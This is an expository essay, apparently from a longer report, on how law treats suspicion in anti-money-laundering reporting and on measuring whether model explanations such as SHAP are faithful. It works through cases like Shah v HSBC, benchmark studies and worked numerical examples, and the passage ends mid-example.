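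In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court majority held that the Commerce Secretary's decision to add a citizenship question to the census was within the range of reasonable options, but still sent it back because the only stated reason seemed contrived. That reason could have justified the decision, but it was not why the Secretary had made it. The Court also said that judges may not reject a stated reason merely because the agency may have had other, unstated reasons.

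These rules bind public bodies, not banks. No court will send a SAR back to a bank because its compliance officer gave a better reason after filing it. If anything, the rules protect banks, because the OCC would have to defend a fine over a bank's monitoring on the grounds it gave at the time. But the cases are useful for thinking about banks because they show that lateness and falsity are separate defects. The census rationale was on file when the Secretary announced his decision, and a bank could just as easily put a contrived rationale in a customer's file on the day it closes the account.

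### Suspicion as a state of mind

What was in someone's mind matters for banks because the law makes reporting depend on suspicion. The leading English case on how much suspicion is required is the Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Da Silva* (2006). Hilda Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars and claimed wages for people who did no work, and the money went into her bank accounts. The trial judge told the jury that any "inkling or fleeting thought" that the money was criminal would be enough to convict her.

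The Court of Appeal thought this was liable to mislead but upheld the conviction. Under the court's test, a person suspects something if they think there is a possibility, "more than fanciful", that it is true. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion need not be clear, firmly grounded or reasonable. Da Silva was convicted under an older statute, but judges apply the same test under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, as in the 2024 case *Jacob Gross v R*, published by the National Archives.

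HSBC had to prove in court that its staff had suspected money laundering. In September 2006 its customer Jayesh Shah, a businessman living in Zimbabwe, told the bank to return about $28 million to the Swiss bank it had come from two months earlier. HSBC reported a suspicion, held the payment until the authorities consented, and later delayed other payments. The Zimbabwean authorities became suspicious of Shah and seized his investments, and he sued HSBC for more than $300 million. By the trial, both sides accepted that the money was clean. HSBC had a defence if its staff had suspected laundering, but otherwise it had failed to carry out its customer's instructions.

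Mr Justice Hamblen dismissed the claim without a trial in 2009, in a judgment published by The National Archives, largely because Shah did not accuse the bank of bad faith. HSBC's evidence was mainly its solicitor's statements that several unnamed employees had been suspicious. In the Court of Appeal's *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), Lord Justice Longmore held that this was not enough. Shah could not challenge the suspicion as irrational or careless, but he could make the bank prove at trial that it had existed. A later appeal concerned how much the bank had to disclose. According to Clifford Chance's *Suspicious Minds* (2011), it had to disclose enough to establish that it was suspicious when it made the report.

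The trial centred on Michael Wigley, the officer who decided which of the bank's internal reports went to the authorities. He gave evidence over six days. According to the High Court's judgment in *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012), the bank had listed nine factors behind his suspicion, and Shah's barrister pointed out that only three of them were in the SAR, which one of Wigley's clerks had written. Wigley agreed that those three alone would probably not have made him suspect laundering. He also agreed under cross-examination that one of the three, concerns staff had recorded in 2003, had not been a reason for his suspicion.

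So the SAR written at the time left out most of the reasons and included one that Wigley later disowned. The judge nevertheless found him "a patently honest witness" and held that HSBC had proved its suspicion. The judge accepted that Wigley had had seven factors in mind, including the size of the payment and Shah's odd explanation for moving the money, neither of which the SAR gave as a ground for suspicion.

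### Whether a score can be a suspicion

Shah's lawyers had also argued that a suspicion generated by a computer program would not count, because no person would hold it. Hamblen thought this "may well be correct", but considered human involvement in reporting inevitable. Longmore found the position "less clear in theory" and could hardly imagine a report with no human input. Neither judge had to decide the point. A bank could now build a system that scores a customer, drafts the report and files it without anyone reading it. If Shah's lawyers were right, an English bank that did this could not prove it had a suspicion when the customer sued over a blocked payment.

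Hamblen also considered a case in which staff suspect one person but a clerical error puts another person's name in the report. He thought one could then say that nobody had ever suspected the second person. The same would presumably be true if a language model put the wrong customer's name in a draft and nobody noticed.

A score is better seen as evidence for a suspicion, much like a colleague's opinion. One factor the judge accepted in Wigley's case was that someone on the team that knew the customer was already suspicious. Wigley gave this some weight because of what that person knew, but he insisted that the decision was his own. An analyst can treat a score the same way, provided she has some idea how reliable it is.

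At OCBC, where analysts confirmed 89 per cent of the model's alerts, an analyst who had read only the score could honestly think there was a more than fanciful possibility of laundering, which is all *Da Silva* requires for suspicion. Even if 98 per cent of a bank's alerts are false, a 2 per cent chance is arguably more than fanciful, in which case every alert would create a suspicion as soon as someone opened it. The Court of Appeal accepted, however, that a suspicion might have to be settled, so that someone who entertained one and honestly dismissed it on further thought might not count as suspecting. This may avoid the result that every opened alert creates a suspicion, because most alert review consists of such further thought.

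*Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) argues that the law is out of date in treating suspicion as a human judgement, because models now produce suspicion and scores shape what reviewers conclude. The paper includes no study of analysts at work, so it is hard to know how often this happens. But the *Da Silva* test would do little to prevent it. An analyst who bases her suspicion entirely on the score is still suspicious, and if she honestly tells a court that she was, it will probably believe her.

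### The argument against post-hoc explanations

A sceptic could use the distinction between reasons and justifications to reject post-hoc explanations altogether:

- A bank can account for a decision only by giving the reason that led to it.
- A post-hoc explanation is not that reason.
- So a post-hoc explanation cannot account for a decision.

The sceptic's argument is appealing partly because it is ambiguous. It could mean only that an explanation is not itself a reason. But that is true of every explanation, including Wigley's testimony about his own reasons, so the argument would rule out any explanation given to a court. The sceptic has to mean that a post-hoc explanation does not state the reason accurately, which may be true of some methods but not others.

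A SAR can be justified by reasons other than the one that actually led to it. Suppose a jealous neighbour tells the bank that a customer is a crook, and an investigator who checks the account finds a week of cash deposits just under the reporting threshold. The bank must report the deposits, and the neighbour's motives do not make the report any worse. The same is true when the investigation began with an alert that had an equally bad basis. The US duty to report can arise even if nobody at the bank has formed a suspicion. England has a similar rule. The High Court explained in *Shah* that bank staff commit an offence if they fail to report when they have reasonable grounds for suspicion.

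In *Shah*, HSBC had to show that a suspicion existed. Its reasons were evidence of that suspicion, and it did not have to show that they were good ones. By contrast, a company must give a customer who has a claim under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* an account of the procedure it "actually applied", so a justification found afterwards does not help her, however strong it is.

An explanation can be true even if it is given late, so the claim that post-hoc explanations misstate the reason is weaker than it looks. The American and English cases on late reasons both allow a public body to explain afterwards what it was thinking at the time. Wigley gave evidence at trial more than five years after the suspicious activity report (SAR), and the judge preferred that evidence to the SAR.

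Defenders of post-hoc explanations can add that people reconstruct their reasons too. When Wigley was asked whether he had found Shah's explanation improbable in 2006, he replied that it was in the internal report and that the report had led to a SAR, which "leads me to believe that that was my thoughts at the time". He inferred his earlier thinking from the bank's actions, much as a surrogate model is built to approximate a complex model from its outputs.

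This reply shows that courts tolerate reconstruction, but not that reconstructions are accurate. Wigley could have been honest and mistaken, and nobody had a way to check. But the judge did have six days of cross-examination, in which Wigley gave up one of the bank's listed reasons and conceded that others would not have applied if he had known more. A SHAP chart cannot be cross-examined, so someone has to test its accuracy another way.

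A model is easier to test than a person in one respect, because a bank that has kept the model and the data can run it again with a changed input. Nobody could test whether Wigley would still have been suspicious on 21 September 2006 if Shah had lived in Geneva. A post-hoc explanation of a model could therefore be better supported than the testimony that satisfied the court in *Shah*. It could also do more harm than having no explanation if nobody runs the test, or if the bank chose the explanation because it sounded good.

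### A customer flagged through a proxy

A hypothetical case shows when the actual reason for a decision matters. A bank trains a new model whose inputs include the country code of the phone number a customer gave when opening the account. This code closely tracks nationality. Because the bank's analysts used to report foreign customers more readily than others, the model has learned to add 0.30 to the score for certain codes.

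A customer with one of those codes deposits $9,600, $9,400, $9,800 and $9,500 in cash over two weeks. The deposits bring the score to 0.40, and the phone number raises it to 0.70, above the threshold of 0.65. The analyst doesn't know that the phone number raised the score. She sees $38,300 split into sums just under $10,000, looks for an innocent explanation, finds none and files a report. The bank later closes the account because of the deposits.

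The FIU should be satisfied with this report because the deposits are real, they look like structuring, and the analyst formed her own suspicion after reading the file. The report would be no weaker if an explanation of the score never mentioned structuring.

The supervisor should not be satisfied, even though the report was correct. A customer with a domestic phone number and identical deposits scores 0.40, and nobody opens the file. The bank is missing structuring that it has the data to find. The analysts' confirmations hide the problem, because each confirmed alert counts as a success for the model and nobody counts the customers it did not flag. An examiner could find the fault by sampling customers below the threshold, or from a faithful feature attribution that assigned 0.30 of the score to the phone number, but not from the analyst's narrative, even though that narrative is sound.

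How a court would decide a discrimination claim depends on the country. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race and applies to banking services. Since a phone code only correlates with nationality, the customer would probably argue that the bank had a neutral-looking practice that put foreign customers at a disadvantage. The bank would reply that she was structuring deposits. That explains why it reported her, but not why it didn't report the domestic customer who did the same thing, and the court has to consider that difference in treatment.

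The bank could still try to justify using the phone code at all. British courts have generally let defendants justify a practice with arguments they did not have in mind when they adopted it, so a late justification might succeed even here. But the bank would have to justify the practice itself, and the deposits in one customer's account cannot do that. It would need evidence that the code predicts laundering and that using it is proportionate. Its past reports are poor evidence because the analysts' own habits produced the pattern.

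Banks openly use customers' links to countries. Wigley counted Shah's connection with Zimbabwe as one factor in his suspicion, while agreeing that it was hardly relevant on its own. The judge accepted this, but in a case about contract, not discrimination. An officer who gives such a reason in court can be questioned about it. Our analyst could testify honestly for six days and never mention the phone number. To find its effect, the court's expert would have to change the country code and run the model again, which would lower the score from 0.70 to 0.40.

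## What makes an explanation faithful, and how faithfulness is measured

Most measures of faithfulness involve changing an input, running the model again and checking whether its score changes. But some published "faithfulness" scores compare the explanation with something other than the model, such as a known crime or a second explanation, so they don't measure whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its decision.

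### Faithful, plausible and true of the customer

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the example of a judge to show why an explanation may need to be faithful and not just plausible. The judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge acts on it.

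In anti-money-laundering, an explanation can also be true or false about what the customer did. The woman with the foreign phone code did split her cash into deposits under $10,000, so an explanation that cites those deposits is true and quite convincing, but they are not why the model raised an alert. A faithful explanation is that her phone's country code added 0.30, which gives an investigator no evidence of a crime.

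A faithful explanation can contain false claims about the customer. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a bug in an experimental monitoring system for instant payments. The software mixed up an account's roles as payer and payee, so a feature meant to summarise outgoing payments summarised incoming ones instead. An explanation that cited a burst of outgoing payments could have been faithful to the model even though the payments were incoming.

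People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlights words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

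They also advise against scoring explanations by comparing them with answers that people have marked as correct. A model can be right for a reason no expert would give, or it can be wrong, and a faithful explanation must reflect that.

### Removing the inputs in the explanation

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two measures in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that classify text, and researchers now also use both measures on payments. Let m(x) be the model's score for a case x, and let r be the inputs that the explanation lists.

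- Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r). This is how far the score falls when someone removes the listed inputs, and a higher number is better.
- Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone). This is how far the score falls when someone keeps only the listed inputs, so a lower number is better.

Both are easy to calculate for the customer who scored 0.80 in the three-input example, where C is the cash deposits, W is the wire and N is the new account. Removing an input means setting it to 0.

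| Inputs listed | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| C and N | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C and W | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| C, W and N | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

"Cash deposits and a new account" scores as high on comprehensiveness as "cash deposits and a wire", because removing the deposits also removes the 0.40 that they produce together with the wire. Only sufficiency shows that the first explanation is much worse. A bank that published only comprehensiveness scores could therefore make a poor explanation look good.

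The last row shows a second problem: an explanation that lists everything gets the best score on both measures but is useless to a reader. The length of the list therefore has to be fixed in advance. DeYoung and colleagues either cut the list at the length people typically used for that kind of text, or averaged over several lengths. With averaging, comprehensiveness is the mean of m(x) − m(x without r_k), where r_k is the top k per cent of words and k runs from 1 to 50. They also scored randomly ordered lists to show what score an uninformative explanation would get.

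Their results include a clear case in which the more plausible explanation was less faithful. They compared LIME with attention weights, which are numbers a neural network computes to weight each word. On movie reviews, attention agreed better with the passages people had marked as important (0.417 against 0.280), but it was less comprehensive (0.129 against 0.187, with 0.058 for random lists). LIME did better on both measures in some other data sets, so the two properties do not always conflict.

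Removal tests assume that some inputs matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption but do not endorse it, and the three-input example violates it. Removing the cash deposits alone lowers the score by 0.55 and removing the wire alone lowers it by 0.50, but removing both lowers it by 0.65, not the 1.05 expected if their contributions were independent. A ranked list of inputs cannot show that some inputs have an effect only together.

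The tests also assume that the data still describe a possible customer after something is removed. An account can easily have no wire transfers, but in a model with 280 features, setting the number of transfers to zero while leaving their total value unchanged creates a customer who could not exist. The model will still score that customer, but the score is hard to interpret. I would treat a removal test as much better evidence if it were repeated with several ways of replacing the removed values.

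Other tests check stability, on the assumption that similar cases with similar scores should get similar explanations. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, ran both kinds of test on a public set of 590,540 online shopping transactions. For stability, they drew 30 samples, used SHAP to rank the features in each, and compared the rankings with a coefficient that is 1 when they all agree. The coefficient was 0.99 for a tree ensemble and 0.50 for a neural network that reads transactions in sequence.

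Uddin and Aziz conclude that the tree ensemble's explanations are suitable for regulatory documentation. But a method that always ranked account age first would score a perfect 1, whatever the model did. Their removal tests are better evidence, and the results are mixed. Removing the tree ensemble's top five features lowered its score on a standard measure of accuracy by 0.19, and removing the top fifteen lowered it by 0.29, as expected. For the neural network, removing five features lowered the score by 0.55 but removing ten lowered it by only 0.07, which is hard to explain. They also describe the neural network's sufficiency of 0.4949 as close to chance, yet the tree ensemble's figure was 0.5000.

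### Overlap with a documented crime

Graph networks need a slightly different test because their explanations are usually sets of payments, not lists of features. *Interpreting Graph Inference with Skyline Explanations* (2025) gives graph versions of the two removal measures, which compare the model's output with and without the part of the graph chosen as the explanation. *PROVEX* (2025), a study of software that detects computer intrusions, applied such a test to GNNExplainer, a popular method that searches for the connections a graph network's prediction most depends on. GNNExplainer scored 0.82 on comprehensiveness and 0.15 on sufficiency, both good results.

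Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, applied the same explainer to laundering but measured something else. They used 5,078,345 synthetic transactions from an IBM benchmark, of which 5,177 were illicit. The benchmark documents which transactions belong to the same laundering scheme and the scheme's shape, such as a fan-out, in which one account pays many others.

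The team sampled five illicit transactions for each shape. For each one, GNNExplainer ranked the surrounding payments by importance, and the team compared the top of that ranking with the other payments in the same scheme. The measure was Jaccard overlap:

Jaccard = |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|

S is the set of payments in the explanation, and G is the set in the documented scheme. If each set has ten payments and they share five, the overlap is 5/15, or 33 per cent.

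For the best of three graph networks, GNNExplainer's average overlap was 21.4 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the network's own attention weights and 1.0 per cent for random selection. On average, about three in ten of the payments that GNNExplainer picked belonged to the scheme. The paper's abstract compares GNNExplainer only with random selection, which makes its advantage look larger than it is over attention weights, the more serious alternative.

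The average covers 35 transactions and hides large differences:

| Shape of the scheme | GNNExplainer | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.0% | 38.6% |
| Fan-in | 34.8% | 11.6% |
| Scatter-gather | 19.7% | 1.2% |
| Cycle | 18.3% | 1.9% |
| Fan-out | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Gather-scatter | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Stack | 4.1% | 2.1% |

An eighth shape, bipartite, is missing because none of the scheme's other payments were close enough in the network for the explainer to consider. Shahbazi and colleagues give a similar reason for the poor result on stacks, in which money passes through several layers of accounts: only 24 per cent of a stack's payments were within the explainer's reach. But they scored the explainer only against the payments it could reach, so distance cannot fully explain the result. The Jaccard overlap reported for stacks is also doubtful, because by the paper's own definitions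 it cannot exceed the share of chosen payments that were correct, which the paper gives as 3.7 per cent.

A more basic problem is that the overlap measures how well an explanation matches the crime, not how well it matches the model's reasoning. Suppose the network flags a payment in a stack because of its size and currency, and ignores the rest of the scheme. A perfectly faithful explanation would list none of the scheme's other payments and score zero. A program that looked up the documented schemes without using the network would score 100 per cent. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against this kind of comparison with marked answers.

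The 4 per cent for stacks has at least two possible causes. GNNExplainer may have described the network badly, which would be a fault in the explanation, or it may have correctly shown that the network does not use the stack, which would be a weakness in the model. A supervisor would want to know which, and a removal test like the one in *PROVEX* could distinguish the two. If the explanation passed that test and still missed the stack, the model would be relying on something other than the stack.

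Overlap also cannot be computed for a false alert, because there is no criminal scheme to compare the explanation with. False alerts are most of what analysts at many banks read.

### Agreement with another explanation, or another copy

Abolfadl had a different problem with the same formula. Banks in the euro area must complete instant transfers within ten seconds, so KONTOGRAPH had 200 milliseconds to score a payment and explain the result. A slow explainer, the "teacher", tried removing connections between payments and took about 576 milliseconds. A fast one, the "student", was trained to predict the teacher's output and took 2.4 milliseconds. The data were 1,562,860 simulated payments between 6,576 accounts over 270 days.

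Across 57 explained payments, the Jaccard overlap between the student's top five connections and the teacher's was 0.904, and the correlation between their rankings was −0.038. Both figures provide little evidence of whether the student's explanations matched the teacher's, because the median payment had only one connection to choose from. With one connection, both lists had to include it, so the overlap was 1 whatever the student had learned. The software recorded the correlation as zero in these cases because a single item cannot be ranked.

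Abolfadl reports this as a null result and recommends publishing the number of candidates with any such score. The problem arose because the highest-scoring payments tended to go to new recipients with almost no history. A random baseline would also have revealed it, since a random choice from a list of one is always right. Random selection scored 1.0 per cent in the IBM study, so its result does not have this defect.

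Even if the 0.904 figure were sound, it would show only that the student imitates the teacher, not whether the teacher is faithful to the model. Abolfadl gives no comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores, which would measure the teacher's faithfulness.

The same study shows that it can be unclear which model an explanation describes. Abolfadl converted the trained tree ensemble to ONNX, a common file format that lets a model run on different software, and compared the copy with the original on 303,129 payments. The average score changed by only 0.000000074, but the copy flagged 774 payments (0.26 per cent) that the original had not. This increased the number of alerts by 12 per cent, from 6,458 to 7,232.

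The copy rounded numbers more coarsely than the original, and the alert threshold was so low, at about 0.0004, that tiny differences pushed payments over it. This would probably happen much less in a system with a threshold of 0.65 or 0.8. But if a bank ran the copy and computed its explanations on the original, 774 alerts would have explanations from a model that had not raised them. The attribution numbers might be nearly identical, but a statement about what would have prevented the alert could be false.

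### Recording the explanation at the time

KONTOGRAPH keeps a log that would help with this. For every decision, it records the model and code versions, a fingerprint of the feature set, and the explanation it presented. It writes each entry when it makes the decision rather than reconstructing it later. Each entry also depends on a fingerprint of the one before, so if someone alters an old entry, a check finds the first place where the chain breaks, and all entries before that point can still be trusted.

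Such a log would settle some of the disputes the court faced in *Shah*, where HSBC's written report left out most of the officer's reasons. It would show what explanation the bank had at the time and that nobody had improved it afterwards, but not that the explanation was faithful.

To check whether a logged explanation is faithful, an expert would have to run a removal test on it, using the same records that an auditor needs to replicate the score.

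The expert should test the wording that people read, because errors can enter when an explanation is put into words. KONTOGRAPH drafts passages for suspicious activity reports from counterfactuals. Some counterfactuals identify particular payments, while others concern only a summary figure, such as a total. The software used one template for both, and for the second kind it produced the sentence "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". The counterfactual may have been faithful, but the sentence presented it as evidence from transactions that did not exist. Abolfadl changed the template to state that a summary figure does not by itself identify conduct to report.

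### Tests on real alerts

Both laundering studies used simulated payments, and there appears to be no published test of whether explanations are faithful to a laundering model running on a bank's real data. The OCBC study comes close because it used a real model and real alerts. In that study, Zhang and colleagues had evaluators rate a language model's explanations of 20 confirmed mule accounts from 1 to 5. The version OCBC chose scored 4.20 for factual accuracy, but this score measured how accurately the explanations reflected the SHAP values the language model was given. The researchers did not remove the listed features and rerun the bank's model to see whether its output changed.

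OCBC gives its language model only the ten features with the largest SHAP values for each customer. Across 400 customers, the fifteen features with the largest average values made up about 46 per cent of the total. The ten for a particular customer may cover more than that, but the explanation could still leave out a good deal of what moved the score.

The nearest test on real financial data concerns fraud rather than money laundering. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, on five data sets, one of which held real transactions from a fraud-detection business. The versions differ in how they fill in a removed feature. The team measured how quickly the model's confidence fell as they deleted features in order of importance, and how quickly it recovered as they put them back.

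The version that replaced missing features with zero scored best on the deletion measure, while a version that drew replacements from customers with particular model outputs scored best on the insertion measure and below average on deletion. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, rated both versions as more confusing than average. Across all versions, higher faithfulness scores were not associated with clearer explanations. These scores are averages over all five data sets, so they do not show how the explanations scored on the real transactions alone.

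Banks rarely learn who was laundering money, which rules out most tests of whether an explanation overlaps with a crime. This only partly excuses the gap, because banks need only the model and its inputs to measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency. OCBC could take a month's 302 alerts, remove the ten listed features from each, and count how many scores fall below the threshold of 0.8. It could then repeat the test with ten features chosen at random.

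Faithfulness would probably be measured as a percentage rather than a yes or no. Jacovi and Goldberg expect this because every explanation simplifies the model and will fail somewhere. They argue for asking how faithful a method is, for which models and which kinds of case. A supervisor could use this information. If a bank's explanations were faithful for 95 per cent of alerts and failed mostly on new accounts, the bank could warn analysts about those accounts. It is less clear what a customer in the other 5 per cent should get. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* entitles her to an explanation of the procedure actually applied to her own data, and a method's average record does not provide one.

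## Feature attributions

At OCBC, the sentences an analyst reads about an alert come from the ten largest SHAP values for that customer. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, adapting a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for fairly dividing a group's earnings among its members. SHAP divides a model's score among its inputs.

### Dividing up a score

The Shapley calculation starts with a stand-in value for every input, swaps in the customer's real values one at a time, and attributes each change in the score to the input just swapped. That change can depend on which inputs were swapped earlier, so an input's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order.

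Suppose every stand-in value for the customer who scored 0.80 is 0, which gives a starting score of 0.05. As before, C is the cash deposits, W is the wire and N is the new account.

| Order | Credit to C | Credit to W | Credit to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, W, N | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C, N, W | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| N, C, W | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| W, C, N | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| W, N, C | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
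| N, W, C | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The three shares add up to 0.75, the difference between 0.80 and 0.05. With n inputs, the share of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have their real values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For the cash deposits this gives 1/3 × 0.15 + 1/6 × 0.55 + 1/6 × 0.15 + 1/3 × 0.55 = 0.35.

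Once someone has chosen v, this is the only way of dividing the score that meets four conditions:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the score minus the starting score.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always make the same difference get equal shares.
- Dummy: an input that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two models' scores, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two models.

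Additivity is the least obvious of these. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Lundberg and Lee also claimed that SHAP was the only method with certain properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) shows that this claim is false as stated, though a modified version is true. Most of the trouble with SHAP comes from the choice of v, which a uniqueness proof does not help a bank make.

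Exact calculation is impossible for most large models, because 280 inputs form 2^280 sets, a number with 85 digits. KernelSHAP, the version that works on any model, therefore uses a sample of the sets. Calculation is easier for tree ensembles. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes two fast algorithms that exploit the structure of the trees, and credits these algorithms with much of SHAP's popularity. However, a mathematically correct algorithm can still give wrong results when a computer runs it. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) found that numerical errors build up severely in Linear TreeShap, another fast algorithm for trees. A bank can catch many such errors by checking that the shares add up to the correct total.

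### Compared with whom?

The stand-in values are called the baseline. Kumar and colleagues suggest reading a set of Shapley values as an explanation of why a customer got a particular score rather than the baseline's.

Suppose the 0.80 customer runs a takeaway restaurant, and the bank compares her with other cash-heavy businesses. Their typical pattern is C = 1, W = 0 and N = 0, which scores 0.20. Swapping in her value for C now changes nothing, because both values are 1, so the cash deposits get 0. The wire gets 0.50 and the new account gets 0.10. These shares add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.80 and 0.20.

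The customer, the model and the alert are the same as before, but the top reason is gone. Both sets of numbers are correct. Cash deposits help explain why she scored higher than someone with none of the three features, but not why she scored higher than other restaurants.

Percentages make this worse, because a customer who gets only the percentage cannot know what it means. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors in which an insurer can use SHAP to tell a customer that driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium. Calculated the same way, cash had a 47% impact on the customer's score of 0.80 with the all-zero baseline and none with the restaurant baseline.

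A bank can have good reasons to use a peer group as the baseline. Cash is normal for a restaurant, for example, and an analyst mostly wants to know what is abnormal. But a peer group can also hide a fault from a supervisor. In the model that adds 0.30 to the score for certain phone country codes, the code gets an attribution of 0.30 when the baseline is domestic customers. The attribution is always 0 if the bank instead compares each foreign customer with others who have the same code.

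In practice the baseline is usually a sample of customers, and SHAP averages over them. The marginal version draws the missing inputs from the sample without regard to the inputs already filled in. The conditional version draws them only from customers who match on those inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent, and a customer's payments, balances and account history never are.

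Suppose the bank gives the explainer the customer's nationality as well as the phone code, although the model uses only the code. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), the marginal version gives zero to any input the model ignores, so nationality gets zero. The conditional version gives nationality part of the code's share, because knowing the nationality helps predict the code. If each perfectly predicted the other, they would split that share equally.

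Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because the marginal version tests the model on customers who could not exist, and the conditional version needs a second model of how all the inputs are related. They add that the conditional algorithm for trees is not set up to credit inputs that the trees leave out. If a bank's trees leave out nationality, TreeSHAP would therefore give it a value of zero in either version, and that zero would not rule out discrimination through a proxy.

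Related inputs also dilute each other's attributions. Suppose the bank records the same wire as both a yes-or-no flag and a count, and the explainer assumes that knowing either one reveals the other. With the all-zero baseline, the formula then gives cash 0.42 and each version of the wire 0.12. The wire's total falls from 0.30 to 0.23, and each version ranks barely above account age, although every customer still gets the same score. OCBC's model includes the ratio of money in to money out over several time windows, so an important pattern could rank lower, or drop out of the top ten, because several inputs measure it.

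### Three models with the same attributions

The formula contains a 0.40 that the model adds only when cash and a wire occur together. SHAP gives half of it to each, which is how cash gets 0.15 + 0.20 and the wire gets 0.10 + 0.20. Nothing in the numbers 0.35, 0.30 and 0.10 indicates that this happened. Two other invented models give this customer the same score and, from the all-zero baseline, the same three attributions:

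| Model | Score without the cash | Score without the wire | Score with an older account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 + 0.15C + 0.10W + 0.10N + 0.40CW | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 + 0.35C + 0.30W + 0.10N | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 + 0.25C + 0.30W + 0.20CN | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The alert threshold is 0.65, so an older account would have prevented the alert under the last model but not under the other two. An analyst who has only the attributions cannot tell which model the bank is using or whether the account's age mattered to the alert.

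Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, where linear means that if a model just adds up separate effects, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties. Suppose a user wants to tell apart two ways the model might behave near a customer, such as rising or falling with some input. If the range of possible models is rich enough, there are models of each kind with identical attributions. Any test based on the attribution alone then satisfies

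specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable model that behaves in the first way, and sensitivity is the same probability for the least favourable model that behaves in the second. Guessing by coin flip does equally well.

The theorem is about the worst case and does not apply to linear models, where attributions give the right answer. It is also easy to misreport. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, cite it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but it concerns methods that have both.

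Bilodeau and colleagues then tested whether attributions do as badly on ordinary models as in the worst case. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 examples per data set, they used attributions to guess whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP was close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were also at chance in many cases.

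SHAP compares a customer with a distant baseline, while these tests measured the effects of small changes near the customer. This mismatch is a fair objection to the tests, but people do use attributions to predict the effects of small changes. Kumar and colleagues give a one-input example in which a large positive attribution suggests that raising the input would raise the score further, when it would in fact lower it. A model for detecting mules could easily behave like this. Mules pass on nearly everything they receive, so the score might peak when money out equals money in and fall on either side. From a high attribution for the ratio of money out to money in, the analyst could not tell whether a higher or lower ratio would be more suspicious.

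Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead running the model many times with different input values. They calculate that for a model with ten inputs and an output that changes smoothly enough, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The scores of tree ensembles do not change smoothly, but they change only at the cut-off points in the trees. A bank can therefore hold all but one input fixed and test every value of that input that could make a difference.

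### Inputs that matter but score zero

Another criticism uses a logical definition of relevance, under which an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gave cases in which a relevant input has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant one does not. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that, for any number of inputs, there are yes-or-no functions for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one.

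*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a two-input model small enough to check by hand. If the first input is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. If the first input is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0. When both inputs are 1, only changing the first can alter the output.

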